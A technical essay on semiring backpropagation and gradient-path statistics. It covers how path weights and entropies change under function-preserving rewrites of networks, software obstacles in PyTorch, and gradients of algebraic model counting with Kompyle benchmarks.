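The last post in *Implementing Generalized Backpropagation* raises an objection to every statistic computed from gradient paths. The programs $y = 2x$ and $y = x + x$ compute the same function and have the same gradient, but the first has one path of weight 2 and the second has two paths of weight 1. Max-product backpropagation therefore returns 2 for the first and 1 for the second, which the post calls "kind of weird".

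The gap between equivalent networks can be much wider. The two-stage example computes $y = x$ indirectly, with a highest path weight of 6 and an entropy of 1.31 nats. A program that copies $x$ directly to $y$ has a single path of weight 1, so its entropy is 0.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan would count this as a failure. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), they propose an axiom called implementation invariance, which requires an attribution method to give identical results for any two networks whose outputs agree on every input. They argue that a network often has more degrees of freedom than it needs to represent its function, so training from different starting points can produce different weights for the same function, and that this should not affect attributions. The ordinary gradient satisfies the axiom because the chain rule gives the same derivative whichever intermediate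 values a program uses.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an earlier method that passes shares of the output back through the network by its own rules, breaks the axiom as path statistics do. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) adds neurons with cancelling contributions to an image classifier, leaving its output unchanged. One version of LRP then moves nearly all its attributions to image regions that have no connection to the output. Cancelling contributions can also affect the top gradient path. Adding $1000x$ and $-1000x$ to the two-stage program changes neither the output nor the gradient, but the highest path weight becomes 1,000.

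### Splitting and merging

Suppose a program replaces one edge with $k$ parallel edges, each with $1/k$ of the original label. (In a computation graph, each copy runs through its own intermediate node.) Every path of weight $w$ that used the edge becomes $k$ paths of weight $w/k$, but the gradient and the total absolute path weight, $Z$, stay the same.

For the entropy, let $p$ be the share of $Z$ that one of these paths had before the split. Its contribution changes from $-p \ln p$ to

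$$-k \cdot \frac{p}{k} \ln \frac{p}{k} \;=\; -p \ln p + p \ln k.$$

The increases for all the paths through the edge sum to $s \ln k$, where $s$ is the share of $Z$ that passes through it. In the two-stage example, two thirds of $Z$ passes through $c \to e$. Splitting that edge in two raises the entropy by $\tfrac{2}{3} \ln 2 \approx 0.46$, from 1.31 to 1.77 nats, and lowers the highest path weight from 6 to 3. Splitting it in four lowers the highest weight of any path through it to 1.5, so the top gradient path becomes x → a → c → d → y, which has weight 2 and takes the other branch at both stages.

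Using the same graph for every comparison does not fully solve the problem. Suppose two inputs to one network have entropies of 1.0 and 1.2, and ⅔ and ⅓ of their $Z$, respectively, passes through some edge. Splitting that edge in two raises the entropies to 1.46 and 1.43, which reverses their order.

Merging reduces the number of paths. If a layer with weights $W$ feeds a layer with weights $V$ and no activation function lies between them, the path from input $i$ to output $j$ through hidden unit $m$ has weight $V_{jm} W_{mi}$. Multiplying the two matrices in advance replaces the paths from $i$ to $j$ with one edge labeled $\sum_m V_{jm} W_{mi}$. If the merged paths all have the same sign, $Z$ stays the same and the entropy can only fall. If they have different signs, $Z$ shrinks and the entropy can rise or fall. In the two-stage example, merging the first stage into $c = -x$ leaves two paths,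 with weights −1 and 2. The highest path weight drops from 6 to 2 and the entropy from 1.31 to 0.64.

### Changes that have no effect

Many common rewrites of a network leave its path statistics unchanged. For example, inserting a node that copies its input adds an edge with label 1 to each path through that node, which changes neither the path weights nor the number of paths.

Rescaling a hidden unit also leaves the network's output unchanged if the outgoing weights cancel it. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines this rescaling as multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $\lambda$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\lambda$. Any path through the neuron gains a factor of $\lambda$ and a factor of $1/\lambda$, so the product of its weights stays the same. In networks that use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, $\lambda$ must be positive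 because $\text{ReLU}(\lambda z) = \lambda\,\text{ReLU}(z)$ holds only for non-negative factors. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) also states that rescaling changes neither the products of weights along paths nor which paths are active. Together, these products and the active paths determine the path weights of the gradient graph.

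The invariance holds only for paths that start at the network's input. If the two-stage program computed $b = -30x$ and $c = a + b/10$, the four paths from $x$ would keep their weights, but the weight of the best path from $b$ to $y$ would fall from 1 to 0.1. A ranking of hidden units by their own max-product values therefore depends on how the network happens to scale each unit.

Batch normalization shows how path statistics can be more stable than LRP. After training, a batch normalization layer only multiplies each unit by a fixed factor and adds a constant. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, merge such layers into neighbouring linear layers because methods like LRP otherwise give different explanations for the same function. For a linear layer followed by normalization, the merged weight is

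$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{w_{BN}}{\sqrt{\sigma + \epsilon}}\, w_L,$$

where $w_L$ is the linear layer's weight, $w_{BN}$ the normalization layer's learned factor, $\sigma$ the variance recorded in training and $\epsilon$ a small constant. This is the product of two consecutive edge labels, so the merger leaves every path weight as it was.

### A change of basis for queries and keys

Attention allows a less obvious rewrite. For any invertible matrix $A$, a network can replace each query $q$ by $q' = Aq$ and each key $k$ by $k' = (A^{-1})^{\top} k$ without changing their score, since

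$$q' \cdot k' \;=\; q^{\top} A^{\top} (A^{-1})^{\top} k \;=\; q \cdot k.$$

The change of basis leaves all attention weights and outputs the same but changes the coordinates that the paths run through. The path from coordinate $i$ of a token's vector through coordinate $j$ of its query to the attention score has weight $(W_Q)_{ji}\, k_j$, where $W_Q$ is the matrix that produces queries and $k$ is the key. The change of basis preserves the sum of these weights over $j$ but not the individual weights.

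An example head has two coordinates, with query $(1, 4)$ and key $(3, 4)$, so the score is 19. Raising one coordinate of the first token's vector by 1 adds $(3, 4)$ to the query, and raising one coordinate of the second token's vector by 1 adds $(0, 5)$ to the key. The table lists the resulting path weights in the original basis, after a rotation that sends $(3, 4)$ to $(5, 0)$, and after a shear that replaces the query by $(q_1 + 10q_2,\, q_2)$ and the key by $(k_1,\, k_2 - 10k_1)$.

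| Basis | Paths through the query | Sum | Paths through the key | Sum | Higher maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9, 16 | 25 | 0, 20 | 20 | key |
| Rotated | 25, 0 | 25 | 15.2, 4.8 | 20 | query |
| Sheared | 129, −104 | 25 | 0, 20 | 20 | query |

The score is 19 in all three cases, but the top path changes from one through the key to one through the query. A larger shear could make the weight of the query's top path arbitrarily large. That weight cannot be made arbitrarily small, because if the derivative through a head's query is $D > 0$ and the query has $d$ coordinates, at least one path has weight $D/d$ or more.

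This freedom depends on how the network encodes word order. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) show in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that the full freedom remains if the network adds position information to the token vectors before attention, as BERT and GPT-2 do. Rotary encodings instead rotate each pair of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. A shared change of basis must then commute with those rotations, so it can only rotate and rescale each pair. The rotation in the table would still be possible if its two coordinates formed such a pair, but the shear would not.

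Queries and keys usually have biases too, and these need the same transformation as the weights. The *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* in TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, treats the biases as weights on an extra input that always equals 1. Its documentation calls queries, keys and values "somewhat arbitrary intermediate terms".

A claim that the top path favors keys over queries is therefore about one particular basis. The function that a head computes doesn't single out that basis, although training may favor some bases over others. The same is true of Du and colleagues' finding that BERT's top paths run mostly through the subject's keys, since a shear can inflate the paths through the keys without changing those through the values. A change of basis doesn't affect the sums in the table, which measure how much the score responds when the whole query or the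 whole key changes.

### Softmax and value biases

If the graph contains the softmax as a single operation, the edge from a score $s_i$ to its own attention weight $a_i$ has the label $a_i(1 - a_i)$. If the program writes the softmax out as exponentials, a sum and a quotient, two paths connect $s_i$ to $a_i$. The path through the numerator has weight $a_i$, and the path through the denominator has weight $-a_i^2$. They add up to the same derivative, but the highest path weight is larger than in the single-operation graph by a factor of $1/(1 - a_i)$. For the attention weight of 0.99995 in the earlier one-coordinate example, this factor is about 22,000, which explains the gap between the two versions.

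Programs often subtract the largest score before computing the softmax to avoid overflow, which adds more cancelling paths unless the program treats that score as a constant. Du and colleagues list addition, multiplication and the exponential as examples of primitive operations, which would fit the longer version, but they do not say in the paper how their library computes the softmax.

Value biases have a similar effect, and they directly affect the comparison between keys and values. Attention weights add up to 1, so adding a constant $b$ to every value vector adds exactly $b$ to the head's output. Moving this constant out of the values and into a later bias therefore leaves the network's output unchanged, and TransformerLens does this by default. The ordinary gradient also stays the same, but the gradient along every path through a query or key changes, because the local derivative of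 the head's output with respect to an attention weight is the value vector.

In the same one-coordinate example, with values of 3 for the subject and −1 for the attractor, changing the subject's key to 1 gives the subject an attention weight of 0.88. With softmax as one operation, the two paths from the subject's key have weights 0.63 and 0.21, while the path from its value has weight 0.88, so the value ranks first. Adding 2 to both values and subtracting 2 from the output changes neither the function nor the weight of the path from the value, but the paths from the key then have weights 1.05 and −0.21. The key now ranks first, although its path weights still sum to 0.84.

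### Is the dependence a defect?

The axiom of implementation invariance concerns how much credit each input deserves for the output. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that such credit involves no reference to implementation details, and they state that their work does not address "the logic employed by the network", which path statistics are meant to describe. When two networks compute the same function in different ways, explanations of how they work should differ. For instance, someone can intervene on $b$ in the two-stage example, but the direct program has no $b$. A statistic that could not distinguish these programs would be of no use for studying their internal structure.

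A mathematical argument supports this defence. Removing all the inner nodes of a gradient graph leaves a single edge labelled with the gradient, so the highest path weight on that graph is the gradient and the entropy is zero. Any further information from a path statistic must come from the choice of nodes, so requiring full invariance would reduce the statistic to the ordinary gradient.

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) is a precedent for fixing such a choice in advance. It attributes a prediction to input features using a causal graph of how the features affect one another, and compares models only under the same graph. It argues that changing the graph "is meant to change attributions". The analogy is imperfect because evidence can contradict a causal graph, whereas $2x$ and $x + x$ are equally correct.

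The defence therefore works only if the nodes have a meaning of their own and the researcher reports the graph. It is strongest for parts that someone can identify and change independently of the code, such as whole attention heads, layers or token positions. It does not justify treating $2x$ and $x + x$ differently, or two ways of computing a softmax, because nobody would describe these as different mechanisms. It is also weak for single coordinates of queries and keys, whose basis is arbitrary. Du and colleagues compared whole branches, but each branch's score came from a path through individual coordinates, so the scores still depended on those arbitrary choices.

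One remedy is to choose a graph without the arbitrary nodes. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) argue that when a computation has many equivalent forms, the easiest one to interpret is probably not the most efficient one to run. They write attention scores directly in terms of the token vectors, as $x^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K x$, which removes queries and keys. One can still distinguish the token that receives information from the token that supplies it. But the vectors that pass between layers still have no preferred basis, ignoring normalization, and rotating them changes the coordinates where the paths begin.

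Another remedy is to put every head into a standard form before measuring. An optional function in TransformerLens factors $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ by singular value decomposition and divides the singular values evenly between queries and keys. If the singular values are all different, the resulting basis is unique up to the signs of its coordinates. Flipping a sign in both the query and the key doesn't change the path weights, so two equivalent heads would get the same weights. The standard form is still a convention, and its top path is not necessarily more faithful to the network than the top path in any other basis.

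When there is no agreed graph, a robustness check can show whether a conclusion depends on the choice of graph. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) develops such a check for weight gradients. Kim rewrites a trained model in an equivalent form, verifies that its outputs are unchanged, and tests whether the gradients still lead to the same decision. Most of the rewrites multiply a head's query weights by a constant and divide its key weights by the same constant. This changes the weight gradients but would not change path weights from token vectors. In 66 tests on text classifiers, typically only one of the three heads with the largest gradients remained in the top three after the rewrite. In the most extreme case, gradients from two equivalent versions of one model selected different sets of four heads to remove, out of 22, and the pruned models were 50.92% and 94.84% accurate.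 Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one gave the same top three before and after the rewrite in all 66 tests.

The corresponding check for BERT would be to recompute the ranking of keys, queries, values and the skip connection after random rotations and shears within each head, with the value biases in both places, and with the softmax both as one operation and written out. If the keys came first in every version, the finding would not be an artefact of these choices. If the order changed, a fair report would give the range of results, along with the total absolute weight and the ordinary gradient through each branch. The ordinary gradient should be the same in every version, so comparing it also tests whether the rewrites are correct.

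Passing the check would not show that keys matter most. Kim notes the same limitation for weight gradients. Putting the models into a standard form made equivalent versions agree on which heads to remove, but removing those heads could still lower accuracy.

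## Software, and semiring gradients of logical formulas (2023–2026)

Repeating an analysis on several equivalent versions of a network, or on models larger than BERT, requires software that computes path statistics quickly. The generalized backward pass takes linear time in theory, but Du and colleagues found that running three semirings on a single sentence could take several minutes with their six-layer BERT. An ordinary backward pass through a network of that size normally takes a fraction of a second. All their experiments together took about ten CPU-hours. Even if all that time went to the 670 sentences of the agreement experiment, the average would be less than a minute per sentence, so the sentences that took several minutes were probably the longest.

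The bound $O(|E|)$ limits the number of operations, not the time each one takes. Du and colleagues wrote their own differentiation library by translating Brunoflow, a small framework for teaching backpropagation, into JAX, a library for fast numerical computing. They preferred readable code to fast code. Their method needs access to a model's weights and its whole computation graph, so it can't easily be wrapped around an existing model. They therefore urged developers to build semirings into the popular frameworks.

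### Hidden additions in PyTorch

In *Implementing Generalized Backpropagation*, two researchers, at least one of them a student at ETH Zürich, asked PyTorch's developers how to do this for PyTorch. Speed was a priority because they planned to analyze large language models such as Llama 2.

PyTorch's engine adds gradients whenever one value feeds several operations, and a PyTorch developer thought this addition would be easy to make configurable. The multiplication is harder to change because it is built into each operation's backward rule, so every rule would have to be rewritten. For $v = u^2$, for example, the rule takes the gradient $g$ from $v$ and returns $2u \times g$, without returning the local derivative $2u$ separately.

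Changing the engine's addition would also not affect the sums inside the rules, such as the rules for matrix multiplication and for adding one vector to every row of a matrix.

PyTorch also has hooks, functions that a user can attach to a point in the network to inspect or replace the gradient there. But the ordinary backward rule still runs, even when its result isn't needed. Hooks also run too late to take a maximum over the separate products in a matrix multiplication, because PyTorch has already summed them. BackPACK, a library that computes additional statistics during backpropagation, can use hooks because it needs the ordinary gradient anyway.

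The developer recommended a tensor subclass instead. A tensor is PyTorch's array type, and a subclass can intercept every operation on it. The example code defines a `MaxProdTensor` that multiplies and copies as usual, replaces addition with maximum, and raises an error for any other operation. The forward pass uses ordinary tensors, and the user starts the backward pass with a `MaxProdTensor` containing 1 as the gradient of the output. Each backward rule that receives a `MaxProdTensor` applies the new operations and returns another `MaxProdTensor`, so the substitution spreads back through the network.

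This code produced the correct max-product results for $x^2 + x$ given earlier. That toy test needs very few operations, and the code would stop with an error at the first matrix multiplication. The code also keeps only one signed maximum, which is unsafe with negative derivatives. This problem can't appear in the test because both path weights are positive.

The developer also warned that the new operations must apply only to the chain rule and not to the calculation of local derivatives. Some backward rules mix the two. For a softmax with attention weights $a_i$ and incoming gradients $g_i$, the ordinary rule returns

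$$a_i \Big(g_i - \sum_j a_j g_j\Big).$$

Expanding the brackets and taking the maximum of the terms would compare $a_i g_i$ and $-a_i^2 g_i$ as if they belonged to separate paths, as in the written-out softmax. To treat the softmax as one operation, the programmer must combine these two terms into $a_i(1 - a_i)\,g_i$ before taking the maximum. The discussion doesn't report a finished implementation.

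### Matrix multiplication with a maximum

Neural networks run fast largely because chip makers and library authors have optimized matrix multiplication. Its standard kernels, or low-level routines, multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. This addition is built into the kernels and the matrix units of graphics processors (GPUs), so replacing it with a maximum requires a different kernel.

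Existing operations can produce the same result by forming all the products and then taking the maximum, but this needs a lot of memory. With 1,000 tokens, vectors of 4,096 coordinates and a square weight matrix, there are $1{,}000 \times 4{,}096^2$, or about 17 billion, products. At four bytes each, they take up 67 gigabytes, compared with 16 megabytes for the result. Working in smaller batches saves memory but still writes out every product and reads it back. A dedicated kernel would keep only a running maximum for each entry of the result.

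Such kernels exist. TensorBFS's *PyTorch Integration* documents a library, tropical-gemm, with max-product matrix multiplication for CPUs and GPUs. The library uses the maximum in the forward pass and computes ordinary gradients in the backward pass, so it doesn't perform semiring backpropagation, but a max-product backward pass could call the same routine. Handling signs correctly would take four calls per layer. If `lo` and `hi` are the lowest and highest path weights, then

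$$\text{hi}[u_i] = \max\Big(\max_j W_{ji}\,\text{hi}[v_j],\;\; \max_j W_{ji}\,\text{lo}[v_j]\Big),$$

because the larger of the two products is the right one whatever the sign of $W_{ji}$. The lowest weight needs two more calls, with the signs of $W$ reversed before each call and the sign of the result reversed afterwards. This works only if the kernel accepts negative numbers and does not start its running maximum at zero.

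The entropy calculation avoids the problem because the expectation semiring consists of ordinary additions and multiplications. Let $|W|$ contain the absolute values of the weights and $L$ the values $-|W_{ji}| \log |W_{ji}|$. The pairs $(Z, S)$ then pass back through the layer as

$$Z_u = |W|^\top Z_v, \qquad S_u = |W|^\top S_v + L^\top Z_v,$$

which takes three standard matrix multiplications. Entropy should therefore be easier than the top gradient path to compute quickly on a large model, although someone would still have to rewrite the backward rules.

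### Differentiating a semiring calculation

The researchers who started the PyTorch discussion also wanted gradients of quantities such as the path entropy. Du and colleagues similarly suggest computing semiring quantities during training to control the training. For example, training a network to have low path entropy would require differentiating the entropy with respect to the weights. This would mean differentiating a program made of $\oplus$ and $\otimes$, which the example subclass does not support.

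In *Fast and General Automatic Differentiation for Finite-State Methods*, Ondel Yang, Corro and colleagues (2026) used Zygote and Enzyme, two standard differentiation systems for the Julia programming language, to differentiate a long sum of products in the log semiring, where each number is stored as its logarithm. Both systems took several orders of magnitude longer to compute the derivatives than the sum, even though the two calculations have the same theoretical complexity. They were slow because they treat every partial sum as a separate node and allocate memory for it.

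Their remedy applies when some function $\mu$ turns $\oplus$ into ordinary addition. The total $z$ of the terms $u_1, \dots, u_K$ then satisfies

$$\mu(z) = \mu(u_1) + \dots + \mu(u_K), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial u_i} = \frac{\mu'(u_i)}{\mu'(z)},$$

and the derivative for each term depends only on that term and the total. In the log semiring, $\mu$ is the exponential function. The two branches out of $x$ in the two-stage example carry total absolute weights of 6 and 9, so the terms are $\ln 6$ and $\ln 9$, the total is $\ln 15$, and the derivatives are $6/15$ and $9/15$. No partial sums are needed, and in the benchmark the backward step took about as long as the forward step.

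The method covers a log version of the expectation semiring. A maximum can't be turned into ordinary addition, because the maximum of a number and itself is that number. Ondel Yang and colleagues therefore handle it separately, dividing the derivative equally among tied terms. They have used their library on graphs with hundreds of millions of edges, but it doesn't run on GPUs yet. They built it for finite-state machines and did not test it on the gradient graphs of neural networks.

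### Counting the models of a formula

Du and colleagues change the operations only in the backward pass, and Ondel Yang and colleagues change them only in the forward pass. In *The Gradient of Algebraic Model Counting* (2025), Maene and De Raedt change them in both passes, as Goodman did for parsers. They work with logical formulas, which matter for systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules.

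A literal is a variable or its negation, such as $x$ or $\neg x$. A model of a formula is an assignment of truth values that makes the formula true. (In this sense, the word has nothing to do with neural networks.) Algebraic model counting gives each literal a label $\alpha$ from a semiring, multiplies the labels within each model and adds the results over all models $\mathcal{M}(\phi)$ of the formula $\phi$:

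$$\text{AMC}(\phi) = \bigoplus_{I \in \mathcal{M}(\phi)} \;\bigotimes_{l \in I} \alpha(l).$$

Maene and De Raedt use the example $\phi = (x \lor y) \land z$. Suppose $x$, $y$ and $z$ are independently true with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. The formula has three models. The model with all three true has weight $0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.04$, and the model with only $x$ false also has weight 0.04. The model with only $y$ false has weight 0.36. In the probability semiring, the count is the sum of these weights, 0.44, which is the probability that the formula is true. In the Viterbi semiring, the count is 0.36, the weight of the most probable model. In the Boolean semiring, it is TRUE because at least one model exists.

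They define the gradient with respect to a literal as the count after conditioning on that literal, which means setting it to true and leaving out its label. In the probability semiring, this gradient equals the ordinary partial derivative when $\alpha(x)$ and $\alpha(\neg x)$ are treated as separate inputs.

| Literal set to true | Remaining formula | Probability gradient | Viterbi gradient | Boolean gradient |
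|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | z | 0.8 | 0.72 | TRUE |
| ¬x | y ∧ z | 0.08 | 0.08 | TRUE |
| y | z | 0.8 | 0.4 | TRUE |
| ¬y | x ∧ z | 0.4 | 0.4 | TRUE |
| z | x ∨ y | 0.55 | 0.45 | TRUE |
| ¬z | false | 0 | 0 | FALSE |

Multiplying a literal's label by its gradient works like multiplying inside and outside values. For $x$ in the probability semiring, this gives $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, the total weight of the models that contain $x$. Dividing by the formula's probability, 0.44, gives about 0.91, the probability that $x$ is true given that the formula is true. In the Viterbi semiring, the product is $0.5 \times 0.72 = 0.36$, the weight of the best model containing $x$.

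The Boolean gradient indicates whether the formula can still be true once the literal is fixed. It can also be used to estimate the probability gradient. If a program draws random truth values with the given probabilities and sets $x$ to true, the formula reduces to $z$, which is true in 80% of draws on average, matching the gradient of 0.8. Maene and De Raedt show that this procedure is equivalent to IndeCateR, an existing method for estimating gradients of discrete distributions, and that backpropagation reduces its running time from quadratic to linear in the size of the formula.

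The expectation semiring, which they call the gradient semiring, gives the entropy over models, which is 0.60 nats for the example after normalization. Its gradient contains the entropies that remain after conditioning. Setting $x$ to true leaves 0.33 nats, all of it uncertainty about $y$, while setting $x$ to false leaves none, because only one model remains. Their table of semirings lists the multiplicative identity as $(0, 1)$, but their multiplication rule requires $(1, 0)$.

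The word "gradient" may seem odd for TRUE and FALSE, which don't allow small changes. Maene and De Raedt justify it by the rules that conditioning obeys. In algebra, a derivation is any map $\delta$ with

$$\delta(a \oplus b) = \delta(a) \oplus \delta(b), \qquad \delta(a \otimes b) = (a \otimes \delta(b)) \oplus (b \otimes \delta(a)),$$

the sum and product rules of calculus. They prove that every derivation on formulas is a combination of the conditionings on single literals.

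### Circuits and the backward pass

Formulas can have exponentially many models, so solvers first compile a formula into a circuit, a graph of "and" and "or" nodes that share common parts. The circuit

$$\big((x \land (y \lor \neg y)) \lor (\neg x \land y)\big) \land z$$

represents the example. Evaluating the original form $(x \lor y) \land z$ directly would give $(0.5 + 0.1) \times 0.8 = 0.48$ instead of 0.44, because it counts the model with both $x$ and $y$ true twice. In the compiled circuit, the branches of each "or" exclude one another.

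The forward pass replaces "or" with $\oplus$ and "and" with $\otimes$, so the choice of semiring affects the local derivatives, unlike in Du and colleagues' method. For instance, the node $y \lor \neg y$ has the value $0.1 + 0.9 = 1$ in the probability semiring but $\max(0.1, 0.9) = 0.9$ in the Viterbi semiring. This value multiplies $x$, so it is also the local derivative with respect to $x$. The backward pass multiplies it by 0.8, the value of $z$, which gives the gradients of 0.8 and 0.72 in the table.

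The formula's set of models also determines the correct gradient, so any two valid circuits for the same formula must give the same result. Equivalent neural networks, however, can have different path statistics.

The local derivative of an "and" node with respect to one child is the product of all the other children. Computing each product separately is slow for large nodes because the time grows with the square of the number of children. Dividing the full product by each child would be faster, but many semirings have no division, and a child may be zero. Maene and De Raedt's algorithm instead goes through the children twice, once in each direction. For three children $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, one sweep gives $\bar{1}$, $c_1$ and $c_1 \otimes c_2$, and the other gives $c_2 \otimes c_3$, $c_3$ and $\bar{1}$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry gives the three derivatives.

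They prove that the backward pass then takes time proportional to the number of edges and memory proportional to the number of nodes, in any commutative semiring. A standard implementation needs memory proportional to the number of edges, which can be as high as the square of the number of nodes. Shih and colleagues achieved the smaller memory requirement in 2019, but only for semirings with division.

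Maene and De Raedt prove that storing all second derivatives for a formula with $v$ variables takes memory proportional to $v^2$ in general, even when the circuit has the structure that makes counting easy.

### The benchmark

Maene and De Raedt implemented the algorithm in Kompyle, a library written in Rust. Their benchmark in *The Gradient of Algebraic Model Counting* used 100 compiled formulas from a 2021 model-counting competition, with random weights, about 1% of which were zero. It ran on the CPU of a 2022 MacBook Pro. The table shows the average time in milliseconds to compute the gradient.

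| Program | Probability | Boolean | Log | Fuzzy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kompyle, all optimizations | 7.8 | 4.1 | 13.9 | 9.8 |
| Kompyle, two sweeps only | 19.8 | 14.6 | 24.4 | 16.9 |
| Kompyle, naive with division | 203.1 | 10.6 | 167.0 | – |
| Kompyle, naive | 289.0 | 10.9 | 238.0 | 174.7 |
| PyTorch | 7,662 | – | 7,621 | – |

The fuzzy semiring's two operations are maximum and minimum. The full version of Kompyle uses division where possible and a shortcut for multiplication operations such as the minimum, which always return one of their inputs. JAX ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes, and PyTorch can't compute the Boolean or fuzzy gradients.

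In the probability semiring, Kompyle was about 980 times as fast as PyTorch. Much of this advantage comes from software designed for graphs with huge numbers of tiny operations, since even Kompyle's naive variant was 27 times as fast as PyTorch. The better algorithm and the semiring shortcuts account for the remaining factor of 37. In the Boolean semiring, however, the two sweeps alone were slower than the naive method.

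Maene and De Raedt attribute the naive variant to Du and colleagues, but the 289 milliseconds is the time Kompyle took to run that algorithm, not the time taken by the library built from Brunoflow. We can also infer little from these results about how fast semiring backpropagation could be on a transformer. A transformer performs relatively few operations, on very large matrices, which PyTorch handles well, and the two sweeps help only when a single product has many factors.

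### Later applications and libraries

Maene and De Raedt mention interpretability as a possible use of the Viterbi gradient and of the conditional entropies, but they test only running time. Other recent software also uses interchangeable semirings outside interpretability. *Streaming Structured Inference with Flash-SemiCRF* (2026) describes a library for models that divide a sequence into labeled segments. Depending on the semiring, the same algorithm returns the total over all segmentations, the best one, the *k* best, random samples or the entropy. The library's custom GPU kernel computes edge weights as needed instead of storing them all, so its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the sequence, which makes it practical for sequences as long as a genome.

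The same approach might help with gradient graphs, since storing every product is also the main obstacle to max-product matrix multiplication. But none of the software described here provides a ready-made max-product or entropy backward pass for existing PyTorch models, and none tracks the top *k* gradient paths of a neural network. As of October 2026, no easily found publication applies either backward pass to a large language model, though a smaller or unpublished project may exist.
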